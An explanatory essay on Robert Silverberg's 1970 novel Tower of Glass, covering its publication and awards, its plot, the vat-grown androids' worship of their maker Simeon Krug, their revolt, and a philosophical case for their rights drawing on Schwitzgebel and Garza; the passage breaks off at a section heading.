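# Robert Silverberg's Tower of Glass (1970): androids who worship their maker and seek equal rights

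## What is Tower of Glass, and what happens in it?

*Tower of Glass* is a 1970 science fiction novel by the American writer Robert Silverberg. Its main character, Simeon Krug, has grown rich by inventing androids and is spending the money on a glass tower in the Canadian Arctic, from which he plans to answer a signal from the stars. His androids are flesh-and-blood people grown in factory vats, not robots in human shape as in many other stories, and the law treats them as property. Many of them secretly worship Krug as a god and expect him to free them one day. He doesn't learn of this until late in the book, and his discovery leads to a worldwide revolt.

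### Writing, publication and awards

Silverberg (born 1935) began as a very fast writer of magazine fiction. SF Encyclopedia's *Silverberg, Robert* lists forty-nine science fiction stories for 1956 alone. The same entry places a second, much more ambitious phase from about 1967 to the mid-1970s, when he produced twenty-three novels, including *Tower of Glass*.

Silverberg wrote *Tower of Glass* in the autumn of 1969 for Charles Scribner's Sons, the publishers of Hemingway and Fitzgerald, who were then trying out science fiction. He wrote it "slowly, with much difficulty", at least by his own standards. In *Other Spaces, Other Times*, a collection of his autobiographical pieces, Silverberg (2009) describes a fire that wrecked his New York house early in 1968. Until then he had typed his books in a single draft, twenty or thirty pages a day. Afterwards he fumbled for words, lost the thread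 of his stories and had to stop mid-page and start over. He kept working because the rebuilding cost thousands of dollars more than the insurance paid, and *Tower of Glass* was the second of three novels he wrote in 1969.

Silverberg later judged *Tower of Glass* and *The World Inside* (1971), his novel about life in a giant residential tower, to be closer to pure science fiction than anything else he had written. By that he meant "the exhaustive investigation of an extrapolative idea". In *Tower of Glass*, he supposes that a company can manufacture people and works out who would own them, whose jobs they would take, where the poorest of them would live and what they would pray to. He did not write this way for long, and by 1971 he could no longer take "all those starships and androids and galactic empires" seriously as forecasts, though he still valued them as metaphors.

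*Galaxy* magazine first serialized the novel as "The Tower of Glass", in three parts from April to June 1970. The artist Jack Gaughan based the May cover on it, according to Author Wars' *Galaxy Magazine, May 1970*. Scribner's published the hardback that October as *Tower of Glass*. Author Wars' *Tower of Glass* lists it at 247 pages and $5.95. The serial ran in *Galaxy* between two others by Silverberg, *Downward to the Earth* and most of *The World Inside*. At about sixteen he had daydreamed of having three serials in a row in that magazine, and in 1970 he remembered the daydream with "a little disbelieving shiver".

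The novel was a finalist for science fiction's two main prizes, the Nebula and the Hugo, and lost both to Larry Niven's *Ringworld*. It lost the Nebula in New York in April 1971, according to Science Fiction Awards Database's *Nebula Awards 1971*. It lost the Hugo in Boston that September, at a ceremony where The Hugo Awards' *1971 Hugo Awards* lists Silverberg as toastmaster. Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 1971* shows the book tied for second place, behind *Ringworld*, in the first awards poll of the fan magazine *Locus*.

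### The world of 2218

Silverberg's *Tower of Glass* (1970) is set in the 23rd century, though some summaries wrongly place it in the 24th. Chapter 2 opens on 20 September 2218, and the action ends in 2219, according to Weller's *Tower of Glass by Robert Silverberg* (2019).

Apart from the androids, the invention that has changed daily life most is the transmat, a network of cubicles that moves people instantly between any two places on Earth. It takes the traveller's body apart and rebuilds it at the destination, too quickly for any pain. People can live on one continent and work on another. In chapter 4, the android foreman Thor Watchman wakes in Stockholm and takes the transmat to his building site in Canada. National borders no longer matter much. There is a World Congress, and a party called the Witherers wants government to wither away altogether. Watchman somewhat agrees with them,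 but he notices that Senator Fearon, a Witherer, keeps fighting to hold on to his own place in government.

People in the novel classify one another by how they came into being. Ordinary humans are "womb-born". Ectogenes, or the "bottle-born", are human children who developed outside a womb, and the law counts them as human. Androids are "vat-born", made from altered human DNA by Krug's process. They have red skin and no body hair so that nobody mistakes them for humans, and they cannot have children.

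Krug's company makes its androids in three classes. Alphas are the most intelligent and the rarest, betas come next, and gammas do the roughest work. Fantasy Literature's review, *Tower of Glass by Robert Silverberg*, traces the scheme to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the state breeds its citizens in graded castes named after Greek letters. The gammas have their own slum in Stockholm, where many take a drug that slows their sense of time. Watchman, an alpha, needs only an hour of sleep in every twelve. At work he plugs a computer into a socket in his forearm and uses it to run the whole site, including the cranes, the next day's meals and the temperature of the soil two kilometres down.

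The androids do most of the world's physical labour. SFF Remembrance's *Serial Review*, which covers the novel's first part as serialised in *Galaxy*, focuses on how this has affected humans. Their working class has almost disappeared, and their population is shrinking, partly because the authorities limit births. The reviewer calls the result "a Darwinian nightmare" and thinks Silverberg meant it as one.

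Another device that matters to the plot is the "shunt room", where two people can join their minds so that each experiences the other's from inside. For most of the book this is an entertainment for the rich.

### Krug's tower

An observatory in Antarctica picked up the signal, which comes from NGC 7293, a planetary nebula (a shell of gas thrown off by a dying star). Nobody can decipher it, and the nebula seems unlikely to support life, but Krug is sure that intelligent beings there sent it. Silverberg puts the nebula 300 light-years away (the Fantasy Literature reviewer Sandy Ferber gives the modern figure as about 715), so a radio reply would take three centuries to arrive. Krug therefore wants to send his reply by tachyons, hypothetical particles that travel faster than light, which were a very new idea when Silverberg wrote the novel.

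The tower will house the transmitter. Krug plans to build it 1,500 metres high, and when the story opens it is a hollow glass structure 100 metres high on the tundra west of Hudson Bay. Thousands of androids work in three shifts, day and night, lifting the blocks into place. In chapter 4 Watchman explains that Krug had to choose between the tundra and a few deserts because the transmitter, once running, will knock out communications, transmats and power generators for hundreds of kilometres around. The tundra suited the beam best. Heat from the workers and their vehicles would turn the frozen ground to mud and topple the tower, so the builders have buried bands of refrigerating cable that run for kilometres in every direction.

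Krug's reasons are in chapter 1, which consists entirely of a speech he would like to make. In it, he says that a billion years ago there were only fish, and the surface of the sea was the roof of their prison. One fish after another broke through and died, until one lived long enough to go back and tell the rest that there was a new world up there. Lizards, apes and humans followed. Krug thinks that perhaps half of humanity would still be willing to return to the water, but that somebody always refuses and goes on climbing. He also plans to send a starship to the nebula with a crew of hibernating androids.

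### The characters

Most of the cast arrives together in chapter 2, when Krug brings a party of guests to celebrate the tower's first hundred metres. Krug is sixty, thickset and nearly bald, with a broken nose he has never bothered to have straightened, and he dresses like a man with no money. His only son and heir, Manuel, is almost thirty, handsome and expensively dressed. Weller calls him "a pliant, shallow playboy", and he takes little interest in the business he will inherit. Manuel's young wife, Clissa, sympathises openly with the androids. Manuel has a more private reason to sympathise with them, as he is having an affair with an alpha woman, Lilith Meson.

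Thor Watchman is the android Krug trusts most and a leading figure in the religion that Krug knows nothing about. His enemy is Leon Spaulding, Krug's private secretary, an ectogene. They compete for Krug's favour, but that is not the only reason for their dislike. Watchman reflects that he must treat Spaulding as human, technically at least.

An accident in chapter 4 shows how the characters relate to one another. While the guests are in the control centre, a block of glass falls from ninety metres up onto the workers below. Clissa hides her face against her husband, and Krug looks annoyed. Spaulding immediately suggests that Watchman had overloaded the computer. Watchman runs out to the injured, praying to Krug.

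### The plot

Watchman believes Krug will free the androids when the time is right, so he distrusts the Android Equality Party (AEP), which campaigns openly for equal rights. Then Spaulding kills one of the party's members, and the AEP uses her death to press for a constitutional amendment. Watchman decides he can't keep waiting. He and Lilith set out to win over Manuel, and become lovers along the way. Lilith disguises Manuel as an alpha, takes him through the gamma slum and persuades him to plead with his father. Manuel speaks to Krug and tells him about the religion.

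Krug is appalled. He makes Watchman enter a shunt with him, and Watchman finds in Krug's mind that his god regards androids as manufactured things and will never free them. Watchman announces this to androids everywhere. They walk away from their work and seize key installations, and some kill humans, including Clissa.

Watchman returns to the site and brings down the unfinished tower. Krug attacks him there. The android is far stronger but cannot bring himself to hurt his maker, and Krug shoves him into a transmat with no destination set, which destroys him. Krug then leaves everything to his bewildered son, boards the starship alone and sets off for the nebula. The voyage will take more than six hundred years, which he will spend in hibernation. Silverberg does not say who wins on Earth.

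### Reception

P. Schuyler Miller reviewed the novel in *Analog* in May 1971, according to Author Wars. The writer Harlan Ellison may have been another early admirer. His undated praise for its "social consciousness" appears on the e-book publisher's page, Open Road Media's *Tower of Glass*. The novel had gone out of print by the time the novelist Jo Walton went through the old award lists for Reactor's *Hugo Nominees* (2011), and Walton admitted mistaking it for a retitled *The World Inside*. One commenter had made the same mistake. Others remembered the novel fondly, though one of them preferred *Downward to the Earth*.

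More recent reviewers mostly disagree about how much Silverberg packed into the book. At Fantasy Literature, Stuart Starosta finds enough ideas for five or six novels in fewer than 200 pages of a later edition, and thinks teleportation and the shunt especially get too little room. The SFF Remembrance reviewer is harsher about the last *Galaxy* instalment, which may be close to half the book. This reviewer enjoyed the slow opening but thought Silverberg then rushed to finish about five subplots, with a starship that seemed to appear at the last minute to give Krug an exit, and that another forty or fifty pages would have helped. Kat Hooper, also at Fantasy Literature, likes the undeveloped ideas that Starosta objects to, because they make the world feel deep. Ferber, the most enthusiastic of the three reviewers there, admires the fast pace and the way the style changes from chapter to chapter,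 from technical explanation to mock scripture to near-psychedelic passages in the shunt room.

Both sides have a point, but about different parts of the book. An undersea restaurant or a slum drug works as scenery even if it gets only a page. The revolt needs more space because the whole story has been leading up to it, yet Krug's empire falls apart within hours, by SFF Remembrance's estimate. Clissa's death suffers most from the haste. She is the androids' most outspoken human friend, but they kill her offstage, and Silverberg gives the event very little space. The same reviewer finds this especially awkward in a novel that draws parallels with the American civil rights movement.

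## Why do the androids worship Krug, and why does their faith collapse?

The androids worship Krug because he made them and because they expect him to free them. They are guessing at the intentions of a man most of them have never met, and their faith collapses when one of them sees for himself that Krug does not intend to free them.

### Scripture and chapels

Silverberg devotes several short chapters to the androids' scripture. Chapter 3 follows the opening of Genesis. Krug is there in the beginning, he calls for vats, the vats appear, and he sees that they are good. He has nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) poured into them and shapes the fluid with his own hands. The men and women who emerge are made in his image, sturdy and useful, but they are created to serve humankind, whereas in Genesis God gives the first humans dominion over the other animals.

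The later pieces of scripture explain facts of android life. In chapter 10, Krug tells his creatures that they will be like the slaves in Egypt and that their suffering is a test. If they bear it without complaint, he will free them one day, and womb and vat will be one. Weller treats this as the religion's basic tenet. In chapter 14, Krug creates the gammas, then the betas, then the alphas, and loves each kind. In chapter 23, androids cannot have children because their lives must come from Krug alone. Chapter 30 reconciles Krug's divinity with his having had a mother. Krug the man, mortal and womb-born, is only one aspect of Krug the Maker, who existed before everything else and carried out his plan through the man.

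In chapter 7, Manuel tours the android factory in Duluth, and readers learn the commercial reasons for decisions that android scripture presents as acts of love. Krug set the ratio of one alpha to a hundred betas to a thousand gammas to suit human demand, and he had androids reach physical maturity in two years to save money. During the tour, the plant's human supervisor starts reciting the three-letter groups of the RNA code and remarks that they sound almost liturgical. The alpha riding with them coughs loudly, doubles over and blames his digestion. Readers can recognize the real reason, because in chapter 6 androids chant those letters as a prayer in a chapel whose walls are covered with them.

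That chapel stands among the storerooms and kitchens north of the tower. Two or three androids always loiter outside to steer humans away. Inside, a hologram of Krug stands behind an altar of living pink flesh, which the androids synthesised the way Krug's company makes androids. SFF Remembrance comments favourably on the contrast with the tower, which the astronomer Niccolo Vargas calls "the first cathedral of the galactic age" without knowing that a real place of worship is a short walk away.

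All the gammas on the site belong to the religion, and so do nearly three quarters of the betas. Members hold ranks such as Guardian, Protector and Transcender. Watchman is a Preserver, which lets him guide the dying. The church has recently opened that rank to betas, and he approves because he thinks the last thing androids need is more exclusive categories. In Stockholm, however, alphas pray in one chapel, where betas feel uncomfortable, and gammas go to their own on the other side of the city.

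### What believers get from it

In his morning prayer in chapter 4, Watchman asks three times that Krug save the androids from servitude. Then he goes to work for Krug. His religion allows him to do both without feeling foolish. If servitude is a test that androids pass by working hard for their owners, a good android never has to choose between serving Krug and wanting to be free.

Their faith also helps the androids face death. In chapter 6, after the accident at the tower, Watchman finds a beta whose back a crane has broken. He switches off the pain, tells the beta he has about an hour to live, and adds that Krug saw him fall and is waiting for him. Two workers carry the beta to the altar, where Watchman leads him through the last rites. When the beta becomes too weak to repeat the letters, Watchman runs a cable from his own forearm to the beta's and keeps him alive while reciting the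 whole sequence for him. Krug did see the accident, on a screen. By chapter 5 he is back in his New York office, angry at the waste of life, energy and time, and wondering how the tower can rise if blocks keep falling.

Androids who take comfort in this faith must also be patient. In chapter 13 Watchman argues about this with Siegfried Fileclerk, an AEP activist. Watchman cites the early Christians, who never formed a party or threatened a revolt. Roman emperors threw them to the lions, but in the end the emperors converted. He is sure that humans will likewise free the androids of their own accord, and that one statement from Krug could bring this about.

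Krug keeps demanding more speed. By 20 December, accidents on the site have killed nearly thirty androids (chapter 24). In January the toll is still high, but morale is reportedly high too (chapter 26). The androids' faith is very convenient for Krug, who doesn't know it exists.

### Who deceives whom

Krug did not design the androids' religion. An alpha from one of his first batches played a leading part in forming it (chapter 16), and Krug is baffled by the signs of it. In chapter 20 workers whisper his name as he passes, and he wonders why androids always look at him like that. His company doesn't program them to worship either, although one online summary says it does. Such programming might have been possible, since the factory imprints a personality on each new beta. But Watchman tells Fileclerk that he has had only an android's normal training, and Fileclerk, who came out of the same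 kind of vat, thinks the religion is nonsense.

The androids regularly deceive humans, and one of their lies gets an android killed. In chapter 11 Spaulding insists on looking inside the chapel. To get rid of him, Watchman has a gamma run up and falsely report that assassins are attacking Krug. Spaulding rushes off and finds Krug struggling with an alpha Spaulding doesn't know, Cassandra Nucleus of the AEP, who is only trying to press a data cube into Krug's hand. Spaulding shoots her dead. Watchman's lie, told to protect his religion, thus leads to the killing that sets the plot moving. He admits this to his fellow alphas, but tells Fileclerk, Cassandra's husband, only that Spaulding had heard of an attempt on Krug's life.

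The plan to use Manuel is slower and more calculated. Watchman introduced him to Lilith (chapter 7) and encouraged her to sleep with him (chapter 22). She tells Watchman that she caught Manuel with sex but holds him by his guilt as part of a second generation that inherited the androids from the first. She then educates him in stages. In chapter 25 she shows him the gamma slum, where he hears people praising Krug and gets no explanation. In chapter 31 she disguises him again to visit a chapel, which no human may enter, and tells him she can make an exception because he is different and because he is Krug's son. *Novel Review*, a reader's account of the book, describes a love triangle here, but Watchman is an odd fit for it. When he tells Lilith in chapter 29 that he loves her, he does so largely because she has just said it to him and the silence is getting long.

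Watchman dislikes the plan from the start because it seems to him close to blasphemy. Believers are supposed to wait for Krug's mercy, and he and Lilith are trying to arrange it. Lilith answers that Krug has been so frantic lately that he may be dying, and that if he dies without speaking up for the androids, they will still be slaves.

A secondhand report of Krug's views decides the matter. Over dinner in chapter 27, Krug calls androids things that come out of factories and says he could destroy Watchman if he were stupid and wasteful enough to want to. Two chapters later, Spaulding has given Watchman a garbled version of the conversation, in which Krug intends to tell Congress that he would never have made androids if he had known they would ask for rights. Lilith asks Watchman whether he dares to ask Krug himself, and he says no.

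This is strange, because Watchman sees Krug almost every day. In chapter 6 Fileclerk begged him to use that access for the androids' cause, and he refused on principle. Now he is using it after all, but through Krug's son Manuel, who is a bad choice of go-between. Krug privately despises Manuel, and Manuel was lying when he assured Lilith in chapter 7 that he had always thought of androids as people.

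Krug never promised the androids anything, so "belief built on deception" is a poor description of their religion if it means that somebody lied to them. The gammas and most of the betas have an unfounded hope and no way of finding out that it is unfounded. Fileclerk accuses Watchman of deceiving himself in chapter 13, which is a little harsh at that point, since Krug trusts Watchman and has never said in public what he thinks androids should be. The charge is fair by chapter 29, when Watchman has a believable report that he is wrong and an easy way to check it, but avoids checking because he is afraid of the answer. He even tells Lilith that he may only have been projecting his own hopes onto Krug.

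### The shunt and the revolt

The androids' faith has already survived one shock. After Nucleus's death, androids worldwide crowd into chapels to argue about whether Krug ordered it (chapter 16). One alpha wonders whether there could be evil in Krug, while another insists that whatever Krug does is good by definition. Watchman calms them with an eyewitness account, which they put into genetic code and send over a network linking all the chapels. Watchman is also shaken by Krug's coolness, since Krug responded to the killing by calling his lawyers. But he can reconcile this with his faith through an argument he has already made to Fileclerk, that he worships the idea of Krug and the man who gives the orders is a minor manifestation of it.

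After Manuel tells him about the androids' religion, Krug takes Watchman into a shunt. Krug had already considered this in chapter 12, when he asked himself whom he could let into his mind and thought of Watchman, from whom he had nothing to hide. He dropped the idea at once, shocked at himself for considering an android.

By then Silverberg has shown that nobody in a shunt can keep a secret or make it look better than it is. In chapter 17 Manuel spends a week in one with five old friends. He finds out that one of them, at fourteen, pushed a gamma off a loading platform and told his father the android had slipped, and that another, at ten, got a beta killed by lying about him. His friends find out about Lilith.

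Watchman now has the answer he was afraid to ask for, and he can't blame it on Spaulding's malice or a misunderstanding. Krug sees androids as things and has no intention of freeing them. Fantasy Literature's reviewer calls the attitude Watchman discovers "contempt" and says it destroys his faith in the tower as well. Judging by the earlier chapters, "contempt" is not quite the right word. In chapter 20, Krug finds Watchman plugged into the site's computer and, to his own surprise, gives him a quick hug. At the dinner in chapter 27, he says that he loves and admires Watchman as he would any exceptional machine. That kind of fondness is probably harder for a worshipper to bear than dislike.

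In theory, the religion could have survived even this, because a believer could say, following chapter 30, that Krug the man is mistaken about what Krug the Maker has planned. But the androids were praying for something only the man could do. They needed him to say publicly, in a statement to Congress, that they should be free, and Watchman had staked everything on getting him to say it.

Watchman tells the other androids what he has learned. They have good reason to believe him because he is closer to Krug than any of them, which is also why they listened when he cleared Krug of murder. Strikes, seizures and killings follow.

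The androids don't turn to the AEP instead, for a reason Watchman gave in chapter 13, while he still believed. He told Fileclerk that humans tolerate the party because its demands are only symbolic. If it became a real threat, they would ban it and lobotomise the troublesome alphas, since their whole economy depends on owning androids. He thought only a voluntary act by the humans could change this. Once he stops expecting that act, he has, by his own reasoning, nothing peaceful left to try. Fileclerk had also pointed out that androids outnumber humans five to one and could crush their owners if they wanted to, though he meant this as something for the party to hint at.

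Watchman may have been too gloomy about politics. At the same dinner where Krug refers to androids as things, the Speaker of the World Congress says he expects alphas to be sitting in the Congress within about ten years. He asks the other diners to keep this quiet, and no android ever hears it from him.

The strike is easy to believe because the religion kept the androids at work, and when it fails they walk out. The lower classes are used to following alphas, and the chapel network can reach all of them at once. The androids can take over installations because they already run them. Silverberg prepares the reader less well for the killings. The gammas in chapter 25 sing that the day of freedom is near, and they are violent, but they use their knives on one another. Before the revolt, Silverberg shows a great deal of human cruelty that would explain a massacre, but very little android hatred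 apart from Watchman's loathing of Spaulding, and the rushed ending leaves no room to develop it.

Watchman's last scene is much better prepared. He brings down the tower, and Silverberg has already pictured its fall twice. In chapter 2 it would fall like a titan if the frozen ground thawed, and in chapter 19 it falls like Lucifer. Then Krug attacks Watchman, who can't hit back. Unlike the robots in many stories, androids have no built-in rule against striking humans. When Spaulding shot Nucleus, Watchman tore the weapon from his hand and knocked him down with one blow, shouting that Spaulding could have killed Krug. Krug is the only one he can't hit. Watchman no longer believes in Krug or expects anything from him, but he has prayed to him every morning of his adult life and still reveres him.

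### Religious readings

Most people first think of the Tower of Babel. In Genesis, humankind has a single language and starts building a tower up to heaven, and God stops the work by confusing the builders' speech and scattering them. Speculiction (2018) finds a biblical undertone in the title, the tower and Krug's hubris, and links his first name to "simian", but notes that language doesn't break down in the novel. The novel does begin like the Genesis story, since by 2218 the transmat has left the whole world speaking one language (chapter 7). Otherwise the parallel is loose. Krug's own foreman, not God, destroys the tower. And although Krug is vain about many things, he gets irritated in chapter 9 when his son's friends admire the tower for its size, because it is only that tall to make the transmitter work.

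Exodus fits the book better. The androids' scripture compares them to the slaves in Egypt, and Manuel's private name for the tower is Krug's Pyramid (chapter 7). In the Bible, the slaves' god opposes their owner. The androids worship their owner, so they are asking the man who enslaves them to set them free.

J. W. Wartick's *Tower of Glass* gives a more theological reading. Wartick credits the androids with "faith seeking understanding", a phrase from the medieval theologian Anselm of Canterbury, and asks whether they aren't a better picture of humanity than the idle, self-absorbed humans they work for. The debate in chapter 16 supports this reading. Alphas including a poet, a historian and a philosopher reason hard about whether a good creator could have allowed the killing.

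The androids' faith also echoes Christianity. Watchman calls Krug Maker, Preserver and Redeemer, and the androids hope that Krug's son will plead with his father for them. The parallel is close to parody, though, because the son agrees only after months of seduction, and Krug has no idea that the androids pray to him.

Wartick is sure that the novel does not defend religion and thinks it could be read as an attack on it. If so, the attack is narrow. The androids are right that Krug created them but wrong about his character, and they discover their mistake because he is a living man in New York with access to a shunt room. Few religions worship someone whose character can be checked in this way. Wartick's other suggestion, that people build and worship "towers" of their own, has better support. In chapter 5, Vargas predicts that people will come to kiss the tower's smooth skin for thousands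 of years, and Krug likes the idea.

For Bob on Books, in *Review: Tower of Glass*, the trouble with Krug as a god is that he is obsessed with distant life and "woefully ignorant" of the hopes that the life he created has placed in him. This reading has the most support in the text, because Krug is a believer too. The digits of the signal have become a sacred number to him. When Vargas offers a far-fetched theory of how there might be somebody out there, Krug cries that he wants to believe it, and Vargas tells him to go ahead (chapter 5). In a speech he never brings himself to deliver, Krug allows that the signal might be God, telling humanity to come and find him (chapter 9). He and his androids are both waiting for word from someone who may not know that they exist. The androids get their answer in the shunt room, but Krug still has none when he boards the starship.

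## What case does the novel make for the androids' rights?

Silverberg makes the case for the androids' rights partly by showing what owners can do to androids and partly by having humans give poor arguments for keeping them as property. The best argument for keeping them as property comes from an android. The androids' claim to freedom doesn't depend on Krug being a god or wanting to free them.

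### Androids in law

In 2218 androids are legally property, and people buy them instead of hiring them. Manuel, touring the factory, admits to himself that this makes them slaves (chapter 7). An owner can have an android killed, as the mother of one of Manuel's friends did (chapter 17). Watchman tells Lilith that he would never risk sleeping with a human woman, because any man who thought Watchman was infringing his rights could destroy him on the spot (chapter 22). Krug's lawyer, Lou Fearon, tells Watchman that an alpha's testimony is worth very little, apparently without noticing that he is talking to one (chapter 13).

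When the Android Equality Party first appears, SFF Remembrance asks how property can take part in politics. Cassandra Nucleus explains in chapter 12 that an act of Congress allows androids to campaign for the rights of "synthetic persons" in their free time. They still have owners, and Krug asks her and Siegfried Fileclerk whom they belong to. Nucleus works for Labrador Transmat, and Fileclerk is registered to a property syndicate in Buenos Aires.

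### The price of Cassandra Nucleus

Moments later Spaulding, thinking assassins are attacking Krug, shoots Nucleus through the middle of her party badge. Krug calls him an idiot, then tells Watchman to have the lawyers accept liability, to keep politics out of the press statement, and to freeze the body until Labrador Transmat collects it.

Fileclerk wants to know how the law will punish Spaulding for the killing. The penalty for murdering a human is erasure of the personality, but legally Spaulding has only destroyed a company's property, which is a civil matter, and Krug will pay. Fearon worries about Fileclerk as a witness and proposes that Krug buy him so that he can't make trouble. Watchman talks Fearon out of it by pointing out that the story would bring the AEP ten million new members.

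Chapter 18, a single paragraph, describes the settlement. The lawyers met three times, for a total of two hours and twenty-one minutes. Labrador Transmat asked for a new alpha and the cost of training her. Fearon objected that nobody could say in advance what the training would cost. They agreed on an untrained female alpha fresh from the Duluth factory and ten thousand dollars for her training. Spaulding approved the contract for Krug, who was on the Moon inspecting a therapy pool at a medical centre he owns. SFF Remembrance incorrectly says that Krug signed it.

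The passage in which Krug's company hands over an android woman as compensation for a dead one makes a stronger case for the androids' rights than any speech in the novel. The man who shot the first woman approves the deal, and the lawyers haggle only over the training bill.

The AEP had been planning its constitutional amendment before the shooting (chapter 6), but now it has a martyr. Fileclerk falsely tells the press that Krug ordered the killing. In chapter 21 a dozen alphas march outside the World Congress in Geneva, following a programme they submitted beforehand, while security robots wait to immobilise anyone who departs from it. They release clouds of blue vapour with slogans in gold letters. The slogans include a question about whether Nucleus died in vain, a declaration that forty years of slavery are enough, and a line from Shylock, the Jewish moneylender in *The Merchant of Venice*,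 "If you prick us, do we not bleed?" The marchers are there for the television cameras; the delegates indoors have seen such protests before and are probably not watching.

### "Only androids"

Senator Fearon, the lawyer's brother, tells Watchman that humanity owes the androids an immense debt. Shortly afterward, in chapter 4, a falling block kills five androids, including the beta who dies in the chapel. Most of the guests watch the accident on a screen and look more startled than moved.

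Chapter 7 returns to the same room after Watchman has run out. Clissa says she is sorry for those poor people, and Spaulding corrects her, saying they are only androids. She answers that androids have names, dreams and ambitions, and asks how he, of all people, can deny it. Spaulding goes rigid with rage, and Clissa apologises for insulting him. She sincerely believes that androids are people, but she also knows that it is an insult to compare a man to one.

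Manuel asks for a sedative for his wife, Clissa, and thinks of the androids' deaths as an unpleasant incident. Krug holds Clissa and assures her that the androids didn't suffer, although one of them was lying outside with a broken back. Alone in his office in chapter 5, Krug reflects that the dead were only androids but that a life is a life. By late afternoon Clissa is swimming in the Pacific. When Manuel says she seems better, she has to be reminded what had upset her, then agrees that it was terrible and asks him the time.

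### Party or prayer

Weller describes the AEP as working for the androids' liberation from servitude, which is what Watchman prays for every morning. One of the leading believers admits in chapter 16 that the believers and the party want much the same thing. But Watchman distrusts the party's methods. While the senator flatters him in chapter 4, he reflects that the AEP will no doubt get three or four alphas into Congress some day, and that androids will still be property.

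This is a good objection to a campaign for seats alone. But in chapter 13 Fileclerk also asks for citizenship and for recognition of androids as legal persons, which would mean nobody could own them. Watchman's only answer is that humans would crush the party before they let it get that far, and he may be right. But the believers need human consent too, and they are in a worse position to get it, because the AEP at least tells humans what it wants. Krug doesn't know that the believers are asking him for anything until Manuel speaks to him.

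It is less clear how many androids the amendment would help. A friend of Manuel's has heard that it would open Congress to alphas (chapter 15). Given the proportions in which Krug makes the three classes, alphas are fewer than one android in a thousand.

### Looking for a relevant difference

The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza offer a way to test the androids' case in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), though they don't discuss *Tower of Glass*. They consider artificial intelligence that reasons as well as a human and can feel joy and suffering as humans do. They include beings that someone has grown from biological material, as well as those that are programmed or made of silicon, so their argument covers Krug's androids.

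The argument has two premises. The first is that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must account for it. The second is that there could be artificial beings that don't differ from humans in any relevant way. It follows that such beings would deserve the same consideration as humans. Under this argument, anyone who wants to treat two beings unequally has to name the difference and say why it matters. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that only psychological and social differences matter directly, so a body's material or origin matters only if it changes how someone thinks, feels or lives with others.

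Humans in the novel distinguish themselves from androids mainly by the fact that androids come from vats. Spaulding's origin, described in chapter 11, makes this distinction hard to defend. His father feared dying before he got a parenthood certificate, and his mother was horrified by the idea of pregnancy, so they left sperm and an egg in cold storage. After an avalanche on Ganymede killed them both, their families spent almost fifteen years in court before a laboratory could combine the cells. Spaulding then grew in an artificial placenta for the usual 266 days. He had full legal rights from birth, including the right to inherit. The androids' growth chambers at Duluth are also artificial wombs. Spaulding differs from Watchman in that his DNA came from two people's cells, while the factory assembled Watchman's on an altered human pattern.

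Schwitzgebel and Garza consider a similar case, in which some members of a society start out as infants built from raw materials, with no human ancestors. They argue that if these members' minds and relationships are like everybody else's, it would be "a cruel moral mistake" to demote them on learning of their origin. A defender of the law could point to Spaulding's family ties as social facts, although his parents died long before he was conceived. His society also had a practical reason to draw the line where it did. According to chapter 7, there weren't enough workers, and people felt that ectogenes were too human to use as tools, so Krug supplied androids instead.

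The androids' sterility is an even weaker reason to deny them rights. Human couples in 2218 need permission to have children, and the authorities refuse it altogether to people they consider unfit (chapter 7). Those people can't legally reproduce, but unlike androids, they can't be bought.

Krug made his androids to serve. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention that a follower of Aristotle could argue that a being made for a purpose may be held to it, though they don't find this persuasive unless the purpose brings with it some difference in mind or social life. Krug's son Manuel is a useful comparison. Krug has intended him from the start to run the company, and wants Clissa to supply the next heir. Manuel doesn't want the job and is bad at it. Krug despises him for this but doesn't own him. Manuel even reflects that Krug gave life to both him and Watchman, and concludes that his father has good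 reason to prefer the android.

Lower intelligence is the most serious of the differences, because it is psychological and, in the gammas, real. How much it matters depends on why people have rights. If rights depend on the capacity to suffer, a gamma under a block of glass has as much claim to them as an alpha. If they depend on the capacity to reason, a gamma might fall short of an alpha, but gammas talk, pray, follow complicated instructions and lie convincingly when Watchman tells them to. That is enough to meet a minimum standard of reason, and a stricter standard would exclude some humans. It might be fair to keep gammas out of certain jobs, but that wouldn't justify owning them. The company also chose to make them less intelligent, through their genes and what it feeds them in the growth chambers.

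Manuel accidentally shows how unreliable human judgements of android intelligence can be. He watches a batch of newly emerged androids lying slack and empty-eyed on the floor and takes them for gammas, but they are alphas.

Silverberg also raises the possibility that androids may not feel as humans do. Watchman jokes to Clissa that he practises emotions for an hour a day, ten minutes for each. In chapter 22 he tells Lilith that he doesn't know what desire is. She replies that by living like a machine he gives people an argument for keeping androids in their place, and he wonders whether the humans are right. The best evidence that androids do feel as humans do is Fileclerk, who throws himself sobbing on Nucleus's body. Watchman has never seen an android cry before. The news report calls Fileclerk's grief "almost human" (chapter 15).

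### What the made owe their maker

Krug regards the androids as his property, like anything else his factories make, though he hasn't always thought so. In chapter 5 he recalls giving them unnecessary navels so that they would look human, and he thinks of them as synthetic humans, not machines. But when Nucleus calls herself a synthetic person, he asks whether she has gone mad.

Watchman turns this view into an argument in chapter 13, while standing beside her corpse. White people had no right to enslave black people, he says, because no human has the right to enslave another. But androids owe their existence to the humans who created them, he argues, so humans may do as they like with them. Fileclerk answers that parents also create their children, but control them only until they grow up. He asks whether a child made in a vat is so different from one made in a bed. Watchman then concedes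 that the androids' legal status is unjust, and goes back to arguing about tactics.

Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss the same argument and reply much as Fileclerk does. They imagine a robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. Its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription, and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. They compare this with a couple who painlessly kill their nine-year-old son because they want a boat. The parents argue that he had happy years, and that they would never have had him if they had known they must support him until he was eighteen. Spaulding attributes a similar excuse to Krug in chapter 29, that he would not have made androids if he had known they would ask for rights. Even if that is true, it doesn't excuse him, just as parents may not kill a child because he owes them his life.

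Schwitzgebel and Garza also argue that makers owe the beings they make *more* than they owe strangers, because they are responsible for those beings' existence and usually for their character. They compare the relationship to that of parent and child or, where the maker has enough power, god and creature. Similarly, the androids who worship Krug expect him to care for them because he made them. By Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument he should, although he does not.

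Even if androids owed Krug their labour, this would not explain how Labrador Transmat, a transport company that didn't create Nucleus, came to own her. A defender of android slavery would have to show that a debt of gratitude for one's life can be sold.

### Alphas, betas and gammas

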